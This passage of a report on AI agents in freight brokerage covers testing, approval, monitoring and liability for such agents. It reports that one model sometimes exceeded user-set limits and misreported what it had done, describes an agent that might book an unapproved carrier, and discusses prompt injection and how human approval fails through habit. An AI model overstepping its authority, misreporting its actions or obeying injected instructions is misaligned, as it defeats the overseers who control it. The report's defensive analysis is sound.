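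In *How to solve agent sprawl*, Thompson proposes keeping many agents but putting them all under one control layer that would apply the same rules and record what each agent can access. He works for Workato, which sells integration software, so he too has a commercial interest. This could provide the single log that McIntire wants without giving every agent the same access. The control layer would become an attractive target, but it could be ordinary software that checks permissions without interpreting email.

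## How operators test and approve agents

Restricted permissions and hard limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but an operator still has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval and what evidence would justify that. Freight companies publish little about how they decide this. Uber Freight, project44 and Chain have each described part of their approach, and recent experiments give some idea of how well human approval works.

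### Three companies' accounts

Uber Freight runs newer systems in shadow mode before relying on them, its chief technology officer, Val Marchevsky, told a 2026 symposium in Chicago. In his example, reported by FreightWaves, the company compares a new routing model with its existing software. Uber Freight also built its own benchmark, because Marchevsky considers general benchmarks a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular company. To automate work on documents such as proofs of delivery, it started with one document type and got disappointing results from several vendors. It settled on a group of models that each handle part of the work. Marchevsky says this removed more than half of the manual work, but the article gives neither an error rate nor a rule for when a system may leave shadow mode.

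project44, which sells shipment-tracking software, leaves one decision to people permanently. Its agent watches for rolled containers, meaning containers left behind when their ship sails, at ports where cargo changes ships. The agent contacts the carrier, looks up other sailings and presents the options to an analyst, who decides whether to rebook. project44 (2026) says this takes under five minutes instead of hours and identifies a risk up to 35 hours before the carrier's standard update. The announcement doesn't say how many of the warnings are false or how many rolled containers the agent misses. The analyst also controls only the last step. The agent writes to carriers without asking, and an analyst who picks from its list of sailings won't consider one that it failed to find.

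Chain's booking agent has the most authority of the three because it can commit a broker to a carrier without approval if the price is within the broker's limits. Chain intends it for freight that already moves with carriers the broker knows, which Kevin Coomes told FreightWaves reduces exposure to fraud. This approach wouldn't stop a thief who has taken over a known carrier's email account. Coomes also says brokers don't have eight months to deploy an agent, and the FreightWaves article doesn't mention a test period.

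| | Uber Freight | project44 | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts without approval by | Doing nothing, while in shadow mode | Contacting carriers and collecting options | Negotiating and booking routine loads |
| People decide | Whether to put the system into use | Every rebooking | Loads outside the limits, and usually high-value or hazardous freight |
| Likely gap | Faults that appear after launch | Sailings and risks the agent never reports | Bad bookings that fall within the limits |
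| Source | Executive's conference talk | Press release | Interview with an executive |

All of this comes from the companies themselves, and the gaps in the table are inferences. Nobody outside the companies has published a test of the three arrangements. The arrangements apply at different times, so a broker could run an agent in shadow mode before launch, then set price limits on its routine bookings and have an employee decide anything expensive to reverse.

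### A review in eight steps

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) supports most of the steps below, although it covers every industry and arranges its advice differently. Six agencies from five countries released this joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency. The freight examples are invented.

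1. **List inputs and permissions.** Write down everything the agent reads and every record it can change, including records it reaches through other software. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose owner checked its permissions only at launch. An attacker who took over a minor tool connected to the agent could then change contracts and approve payments. The list therefore needs an owner and a date for the next check.

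2. **Rank actions by cost and reversibility.** Asking a carrier for a status update costs almost nothing. Rebooking a container may cost a fee and a week's delay, and a changed delivery address can cost the whole load. The agencies add likelihood as a third criterion. They also say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave this to the agent.

3. **Build test cases from past exceptions.** Collect last year's disputed invoices, missed pickups and deliveries to the wrong town, and record how staff should have handled each one. Add ordinary orders, or the test won't show how often the agent raises a false alarm. Past exceptions include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so experienced clerks should contribute cases that nearly went wrong.

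4. **Commission authorised adversarial testing.** Testers with written permission try to make the agent take a forbidden action, in a copy of the system that contains invented shipments. The copy protects real carriers and customers, who haven't agreed to take part. The result to record is whether the address or the payment changed. An odd reply matters much less.

5. **Run in shadow mode.** Compare the agent's decisions with those of staff, and have someone judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. That person should also check a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the clerk may have made the same mistake. Shadow mode suits reading and planning better than negotiation. A carrier who never receives the agent's counteroffer can't reply to it, so the broker can compare only the opening message.

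6. **Grant authority in steps.** The agent might first draft bookings for an employee to send, then book loads worth under $20,000 with ten familiar carriers, then work with more carriers. Before each step, the operator should write down the result that would justify the next one and the result that would take authority away. Otherwise the decision will tend to depend on how busy the office is.

7. **Monitor.** Record what the agent read, what it did, and which versions of the model and instructions it used, in a log the agent can't edit. Investigate sudden changes in figures that are normally stable. A fall in the share of orders passed to staff may mean that the agent has improved or that it has stopped recognising difficult orders.

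8. **Rehearse shutdown and manual working.** Revoke the agent's access, find the bookings it left half finished, and run a morning without it. Entering C.H. Robinson's 5,500 daily orders by hand, for example, would take about 80 people a full day. A company that has moved those people to other jobs can switch the agent off but can't keep all its freight moving, so it should decide in advance which orders come first.

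### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose an operator wants evidence that its agent's error rate is below 0.1%, or 5.5 wrong orders a day at C.H. Robinson's volume. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system with an error rate of 0.1% should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

```
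0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995
```

About 3,000 cases without an error are therefore enough. As a shortcut, the operator can divide 3 by the error rate it wants to rule out.

At 5,500 orders a day, 3,000 cases arrive in about 13 hours. A class that makes up 1% of orders, perhaps those for hazardous goods, produces only 55 cases a day, so the same test takes 55 days. A clean result on 3,000 orders of all kinds is weak evidence about that class, because only about 30 of them would belong to it. An agent that got 5% of such orders wrong would still have a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of handling all 30 correctly. A broker that deploys an agent within a few weeks will therefore know much less about how it handles unusual loads than about how it handles everyday freight.

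If the agent makes one error, the operator needs about 4,740 cases instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Even a good agent will often make one, since an agent with a true error rate of 0.03% has only a 41% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The operator should fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors beforehand. If it instead extends the test after each error until the result looks acceptable, its real confidence will be lower than 95%.

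The cases also have to be independent, and freight orders often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 orders come from 60 customers, each of whom sent the same form 50 times. An agent that reads a form correctly once will probably read it correctly 50 times, so the operator may learn little more from the sample than from 60 independent cases. If the agent makes no errors in 60 cases, the operator can conclude only that its error rate on a new customer's form is below about 5%.

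The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judgements about teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Checking an order against an email is probably easier than judging a lesson, but if freight clerks also caught only 44% of errors, the operator would need about 6,800 orders with no errors found, instead of 3,000.

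None of these numbers applies to an attacker. The 95% figure describes future cases drawn at random from the same population as the sample, and an attacker chooses cases deliberately.

Adversarial tests are better evidence, but similar limits apply. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an outside firm's test of the AI company's programming agent. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models when an automatic check was running. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Treated as 72 independent cases, the results put the success rate of such attacks below about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. The attacks had also been tuned against a different model. An attacker who could practise on the real system might do better, and a larger sample would not rule this out.

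### What an approver sees

Operators usually rely on human approval for what tests can't cover. It works only if the approver can tell from the request that something is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows that this is difficult when agents carry out tasks with several steps, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In a freight office, an agent might ask to update a carrier's telephone number. An hour later it asks to change the carrier's bank account and reports that someone at the number on file has confirmed the change. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but if the new number belongs to a thief, it was the thief who confirmed the new bank account.

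An approval request may also fail to explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a technical command without its effect on the files. A dispatcher asked to approve a database update on a load record faces the same problem. She could more easily question a request that read, "Send this $270,000 load to Dayton instead of Columbus, as requested in an email from an hour ago." In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For a change of delivery address, the prompt would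 show how long remains before the truck unloads.

### How volume and habit weaken approval

Employees review even clear approval requests less carefully when they see hundreds of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the reviewer will reflexively approve a malicious action late in the longer queue. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. Their agreement on 125 agent actions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two dispatchers might therefore treat the same request differently even when neither is tired.

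Anthropic measured the effect of habit in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer.

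Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects and had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocks everything would score 100%. These limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since the same kind of tester did worse after more prompts. Anthropic also found that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to read more carefully when a request describes something they have an opinion about.

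In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three kinds of approval on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
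| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model handles routine actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules performed worst because people avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. In the second arrangement, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant, and people still approved 46% of them. Accurate flagging does not help much if the reviewer has no good reason to refuse.

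Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task, but few let it announce the trip publicly. Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the two results don't conflict. Supervising was the whole task for Yan's participants, and 18 prompts gave them little time to start approving out of habit, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted during other work. A freight employee with a full day's loads to cover is more like Anthropic's testers.

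Automation can increase that workload. Coomes suggests that an employee who handles 100 loads a day might handle 150 if Chain's agent books 20% to 40% of them. The employee would still have 90 to 120 loads, all from the difficult part of the business, plus whatever the agent refers back.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), checking a very accurate system can become more expensive because human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often. The paper also notes that if the volume of work triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). A broker whose agent lets it take three times as many bookings could therefore have a lower error rate and more stolen loads.

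Some evidence favours human reviewers more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of this bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the worst results came from paid online participants with no stake in the answer. A dispatcher who knows the customer and will have to explain a lost load may do much better than 13.6%. Nobody has published a figure for freight, but a broker could measure its own by planting a few false requests among the real ones.

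### The case for automatic limits and sampled audits

Given this evidence, an operator could reasonably let an agent carry out most actions without approval, restrict it with ordinary software, and check a random sample of its actions afterwards. A software limit works equally well on the first and five-hundredth request of the day. In the Beer Game experiments, a simple spending cap reduced one model's worst cost by 45%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms moving toward this approach. Microsoft, for instance, argues that an agent should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

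Checking a random sample of orders takes far less time than approving every one. Suppose a company with 5,500 orders a day checks 100 of them at random, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Approving all 5,500 would take 46 hours even at 30 seconds each, and few people could properly compare an order with an email in 30 seconds. If a fault raises the error rate to 1%, the daily sample has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of including a wrong order on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. After three days, the agent will have entered about 165 wrong orders. Staff could correct many of them before pickup, but some trucks would already have gone to the wrong place.

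Random samples also find errors that no automatic flag would catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of American food benefit payments. When software flagged every error it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27. When the software flagged only 60% of those errors, the figures were 17 and 25. The results depend on assumed detection and correction rates, but the reason for the difference applies to freight. A random sample will eventually include the kinds of mistake that the software never learned to recognise.

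Audits also depend on attentive people, though fewer of them, with more time for each case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test reviewers, rotating staff between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Planted errors also help auditors estimate how many real errors they missed. If they find four real errors in 1,000 orders but only eight of 20 planted ones, they are catching about 40%, and the true number of errors is probably nearer ten. The paper also says that a reviewer should not benefit when an output is approved. In a brokerage, that would exclude an employee who earns commission on every load covered.

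Audits are a weak safeguard where the loss is immediate and permanent, because they can't recover a load that a thief has already collected. Automatic checks can't fully replace people there either. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and an attacker who finds one that passes can reuse it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For a changed bank account or delivery address, it is better to block the action until an employee has confirmed it through an independent channel. Confirming it requires the employee to find out a fact, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve". This is practical only if the company has kept routine actions out of the employee's queue.

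### Why a change needs a new test

Test results and a good service record apply only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced them. An early public failure in parcel delivery followed a change to such a combination. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer looking for a missing parcel, got the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear and to write poems criticising the company, according to the OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024). DPD said that it had used AI in the chat successfully for years (Silicon UK, *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*), but that an error had occurred after a system update the day before and it had immediately disabled the AI element (Fortune, 2024).

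The only evidence that the update caused the chatbot's behavior is DPD's statement, which doesn't explain what the update changed. A determined customer might have provoked the older version too. The damage was mostly embarrassment because the chatbot could only write replies. An agent authorized to book freight could have made a day's worth of bookings before anyone noticed.

A model can change even if a company leaves its own software alone. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update them without publishing what changed. It recommends treating a move to another model as a new release of the whole system. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of several Claude models, newer versions broke output formats that older ones had followed, and one wrote its program in the wrong language. A freight system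 that expects only a number in the price field could fail if a new model adds a sentence of explanation. One program also passed every test one day and failed one of them the next, with no new version announced. The paper suggests that the provider changed the model without saying so, but a model's answers vary between runs, so one failure isn't enough to confirm this.

A new model's self-reported compliance can't replace a test. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same rules, memory and role and ran 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated fields. All three models' self-reports indicated full compliance with the policy, but their decisions under pressure differed. Some changes of model altered behaviour significantly and others didn't, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will go smoothly because an earlier one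 did.

A more capable model can also be worse at staying within its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up on hard tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Persistence is useful when a freight company's agent has to check every warehouse order, but it becomes dangerous if the agent can't reach the approved carrier and starts looking for another. A test that counted only completed bookings would reward the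 agent even if it booked an unapproved carrier. OpenAI found this problem before release, but a provider is unlikely to test whether its model respects a particular broker's list of approved carriers.

Changing an agent's instructions or tools can do as much damage as changing its model. Suppose a pricing tool that used to return the total price starts returning the price per mile. The model and its instructions are the same, but the agent now offers a carrier $3 for a trip to Columbus. A price limit that sets only a maximum would allow the offer.

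*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which the company reruns whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the main documents the system draws on. The tests look for broken rules, since the wording will differ anyway. *RADE* (2026) provides a simple measure of what has changed between version t and version t + 1:

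```
D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x) ]
```

Here x is a request and g is the outcome the system chooses, such as answering the request, carrying it out or passing it to an employee. Suppose both versions pass 60 of 1,000 test orders to staff, but only 30 of these are the same orders. The new version then handles 30 orders alone that the old one passed to staff, and passes on 30 that the old one handled alone, so D is 60 / 1,000 = 6% even though the totals are the same. Some of these changes may be improvements, but someone should look at all 60. D doesn't count an order that both versions enter but only one enters correctly, so the company also has to check the contents of the orders.

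Testing on stored orders matters most for rare freight. If a broker changes its agent's instructions every month, a class of freight with 55 orders a day produces only about 1,650 live cases before the next change. Even if the agent handles all of them correctly, they support an upper limit of only about 0.18% on its error rate, and the count restarts after the change. Replaying 3,000 stored orders whose correct handling is known takes hours, while collecting that many live orders would take 55 days. But the broker has to keep adding recent orders, because developers will gradually adjust the agent to the old ones and customers will change their forms.

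## Laws, official guidance and liability

Most tests that operators run on their agents are voluntary. The main European and American security rules require some transport companies to manage computer risks and report incidents, but they don't cover most freight brokers and trucking companies. A broker's strongest legal reason to supervise a booking agent is probably the risk of a lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) that federal law does not stop people injured in truck crashes from suing the broker that chose the carrier.

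### Three sets of binding rules

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including shipping lines, ports and couriers | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers; report significant incidents | 18 October 2024, through national laws | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" companies, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
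| EU's AI Act, high-risk rules | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US Coast Guard's maritime cybersecurity rule | American-flagged ships, port terminals and offshore facilities with security plans | Appoint a cybersecurity officer, train staff, write a plan, report incidents | 16 July 2025, with later deadlines for some duties | Civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation |

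**NIS2.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers airlines, railways, ports, shipping lines, couriers and the road authorities that control traffic, among others, but not road hauliers, forwarders or freight brokers. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and a small turnover are usually exempt.

The directive can cover some companies in a shipment and not others. For the pumps from Stuttgart, it covers the ocean carrier and the European port. It also covers the pump maker if that company is large enough, because machinery manufacturers are on the list. It doesn't cover the forwarder that exchanges emails with all of them, unless national law goes further or the authorities have designated the forwarder as critical.

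The duties can still reach the forwarder indirectly. A covered company must consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers and service providers, so the pump maker may ask how the forwarder controls its quoting agent. A shipping line that buys an agent from a software vendor has the same duty.

The required measures include risk analysis, access control, backups, training and a way to assess whether the safeguards work. They don't mention AI, but they apply to any system a company uses in its operations, so an AI agent's login needs the same attention as an employee's. Directors must approve and oversee the measures, and can be liable for failures.

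A covered company must also report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of discovering it, and a final report within a month of that notification.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. A hidden instruction that makes an agent change delivery addresses clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether an agent's own mistake does. An agent that misreads 500 order forms also leaves false records, though its owner could argue that the system was inaccurate but secure. Reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability under the directive,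 so companies have one less reason not to report a doubtful case.

National law sets the maximum fines, which must be at least a certain amount. A shipping line with worldwide turnover of €2 billion would normally be an "essential" company, so its maximum fine must be at least €40 million. A courier of the same size would normally be "important", with a maximum of at least €28 million.

The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule doesn't cover foreign-flagged ships, trucking companies or brokers' offices. A terminal that connects a language model agent to its gate or crane systems would presumably have to include that connection in its cybersecurity assessment. As published in January 2025, the rule gives owners until July 2027 to submit their cybersecurity plans. Besides fining a terminal, the Coast Guard can restrict its operations, which may cost the terminal far more.

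### When the AI Act treats a transport system as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to manage road traffic and AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The duties for road traffic systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for road traffic, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

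A freight-quoting agent that reads a customer's email and replies with a price would almost certainly not be high-risk. The European Union explains in the amending law that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems intended only for assistance, optimisation, efficiency or automation.

Some lighter duties still apply. The forwarder must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI; the earlier, stricter duty was to ensure it. The agent's supplier must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Chain says that carriers mostly believe its agent is their usual broker, which would be a problem if the company sold the agent in the EU. The Act would apply even though Chain is based in Nevada, because it covers suppliers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, according to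 the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The classification could change if the forwarder used the agent for another task. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, and it covers systems that allocate work based on a person's behaviour. An agent that assigned the best loads to individual drivers based on their past conduct might be high-risk, even though this task has nothing to do with traffic safety.

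A tunnel safety system that detects a stalled truck and closes the lane before another vehicle hits it would be high-risk from December 2027, because it helps manage road traffic and is meant to prevent injury. Its supplier would have to manage risks, test accuracy and security, and build in logging. The road authority would have to assign competent people to oversee it.

A program that retimes traffic signals to shorten queues is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, which suggests that it isn't high-risk, but a fault could cause a collision. The supplier determines the intended purpose, so it has some incentive to describe a borderline system as an efficiency tool. A road authority should compare that description with what the system will control. Three further provisions on safety components, including a new Article 6(1a), apply only from August 2028, according to Digital Policy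 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

### Official guidance

In December 2025, American, Australian and other allied agencies published joint principles on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as cranes and rail switches. The principles advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether the equipment needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. This advice matters to a port that wants a language model to direct its cranes, but has little bearing on a broker whose model reads email.

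The May 2026 joint guidance on agents is closer to a broker's needs because it gives advice on permissions and human approval. On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued another joint statement. In response, Wilkens (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity in the freight industry* that basic security still matters to freight companies now that attackers use AI.

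No agency can fine a company merely for ignoring this guidance, but it can still have legal consequences. NIS2 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and relevant standards, and a regulator might consult the guidance to judge what is appropriate. A lawyer for an injured person could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A broker that promises in a contract to follow the guidance is also legally bound to that customer to do so.

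### What Moffatt decided

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply also linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused his request for a refund.

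The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

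Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 instead of C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

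Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the evidence was thin. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and lost its contractual defence because it didn't produce the contract. A freight company with clear terms and good lawyers might do better, especially against another business.

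The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case applied a standard of reasonable care, so it didn't decide that a company must pay for every wrong answer. A forwarder that had tested its quoting agent and corrected known faults would have a defence that Air Canada never offered. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal had no reason to decide when an agent can bind its owner to a booking or a price.

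### What Montgomery decided

Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer, which had stopped beside an Illinois road. C.H. Robinson had arranged the other truck's load with the carrier Caribe Transport II. Montgomery says the carrier had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, with deficiencies in driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate, and that C.H. Robinson should have known hiring it was dangerous.

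The lower courts dismissed the claim against C.H. Robinson without deciding whether the company had been careless. A 1994 law bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, and the courts held that it also blocked this kind of suit. But the law has an exception for state authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". On 14 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the exception applies because choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court.

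C.H. Robinson may still win, because Montgomery must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injuries. In a concurring opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and used reputable carriers. He also expected the proximate cause requirement to limit their liability, because plaintiffs must show a sufficiently close link between the carelessness and the harm.

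The suit dates from 2019, before C.H. Robinson introduced its language-model agents, and the opinions don't discuss AI. They leave open how much checking a reasonable broker must do, and whether software that can check every carrier in seconds will raise that standard. A jury might be more likely to fault a broker for missing a safety rating if a program could have read it at almost no cost.

Whether cargo owners can sue brokers over theft is also unsettled. The Supreme Court mentioned *Aspen v. Landstar*, in which an appeals court blocked a claim against a broker that gave a load to a thief posing as a registered carrier. In *Montgomery*, the Court rejected the appeals court's narrow reading of "motor vehicles", but the exception protects only rules about safety, so the owner of the stolen goods would still have to show that a theft claim concerns safety.

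### An unsafe carrier with a good carrier's record

In a hypothetical case, an Ohio broker's agent needs a truck to carry pumps from the port of Norfolk to Columbus. A company with badly maintained trucks has taken over a reputable carrier's identity by changing the contact details in the federal register. The agent checks the company against the altered register and books the truck. The truck's brakes fail, injuring a motorist, and the injuries cost $5 million.

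The motorist can sue the driver and the company that ran the truck. The reputable carrier's insurer may refuse to pay because the carrier never operated the truck. If the impostor's insurance pays $750,000, the motorist is still $4.25 million short, and the broker is an obvious company to sue for the rest.

Because the trip crosses state lines, *Montgomery* allows the claim to proceed. An Ohio court doesn't have to follow *Moffatt*, but blaming the agent is unlikely to work because the broker chose the software and gave it authority to book. The two cases suggest that the strength of the claim would depend largely on what the broker checked.

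| What the evidence shows | Likely effect on the claim against the broker |
|---|---|
| The contact details had changed nine days earlier, and the agent ignored the broker's rule to call the old number | Strong, because the broker knew of the danger and failed to apply its own safeguard |
| The details had changed, but the broker never looked for changes | Arguable, since federal rules don't require such a check, but the FBI had publicly warned of the scheme |
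| An employee called a number from earlier dealings, and a thief had redirected the line | Weaker, because the broker took a sensible precaution that failed |
| The broker has no record of what the agent checked | Difficult to defend, even if the agent did everything right |

The broker could also argue that the fraud and the bad brakes caused the crash, not its method of checking carriers. The motorist would reply that brokers check carriers to keep unsafe trucks off the road. Neither case settles that argument.

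If the pumps had travelled only from Cleveland to Columbus, the broker might have avoided the suit. The 1994 law has a separate provision on brokers' services within one state, and it contains no safety exception. Kavanaugh wrote that everyone in the case agreed this provision blocks such suits, and he called the difference an anomaly. The same agent could therefore make the same mistake on an interstate load and an in-state load, and expose the broker to a suit only over the interstate one.

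### Contract terms, records and reporting

The broker may try to recover its losses from the software vendor, depending on their contract. If the contract limited the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $60,000, for example, the broker or its insurer would still have to pay $4.19 million of a $4.25 million judgment, even if the vendor was entirely responsible for the agent's fault. An indemnity, which is a promise by the vendor to cover the broker's losses, helps only if it is exempt from this limit and the vendor can afford to pay.

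Foley & Lardner's *Securing Digital Supply Chains* contains a law firm's general advice on suppliers, which is to put security requirements in contracts, audit suppliers regularly, limit their access and consider requiring certification. For an agent, a broker would also want terms on:

- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before changing the model, instructions or tools, with enough time for the broker to repeat its tests.
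- **Logs.** The broker can export a record of what the agent read and did, and keep it after the contract ends.
- **Testing.** The broker may hire testers to try to manipulate the agent in a copy of the system.
- **Incidents.** The vendor reports a suspected breach within hours. Under NIS2 the 24 hours run from when the covered company becomes aware, but late notice from a vendor still gives an attacker more time.
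- **Liability.** The contract states who pays for a wrong booking, and the limit reflects the largest load or injury claim, not the subscription price.

A small broker may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still reduce its risk by limiting what the agent may book, and it should ask its insurer whether the policy covers bookings made by software. *Two Supreme Court Decisions, One Direction for Transportation & Logistics Litigation*, by the law firm Colodny Fass, recommends reviewing insurance, indemnity clauses, carrier checks and record-keeping together.

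Federal rules require brokers to keep transaction records for three years. The records identify the parties and payments but don't show why the broker considered a carrier safe. Three years may also be too short, since Montgomery's suit is still unresolved after seven. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document how they check carriers and to set a reasonable selection policy.

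For each booking, the broker should save a dated copy of the carrier's federal record, the agent's checks and their results, the versions of the model and instructions, and the name of anyone who approved an exception. The broker may not be able to reconstruct these later, because the agency may have corrected the altered entry and the vendor may have retired the model. Records can hurt the broker by proving that the agent ignored a warning. But a lack of evidence can also hurt, as it did in *Moffatt*, where Air Canada gave no evidence of the correct discounted fare and the tribunal assumed that any evidence wouldn't have helped the airline.

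Neither NIS2 nor the Coast Guard rule would require the Ohio broker to report the altered entry. The broker should still tell the real carrier, the federal register's operators, the FBI and its own insurer at once, because the impostor may be bidding on other brokers' loads. It should also stop the agent from booking carriers whose details changed recently until the broker knows how the check failed.

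### Should freight have its own rules?

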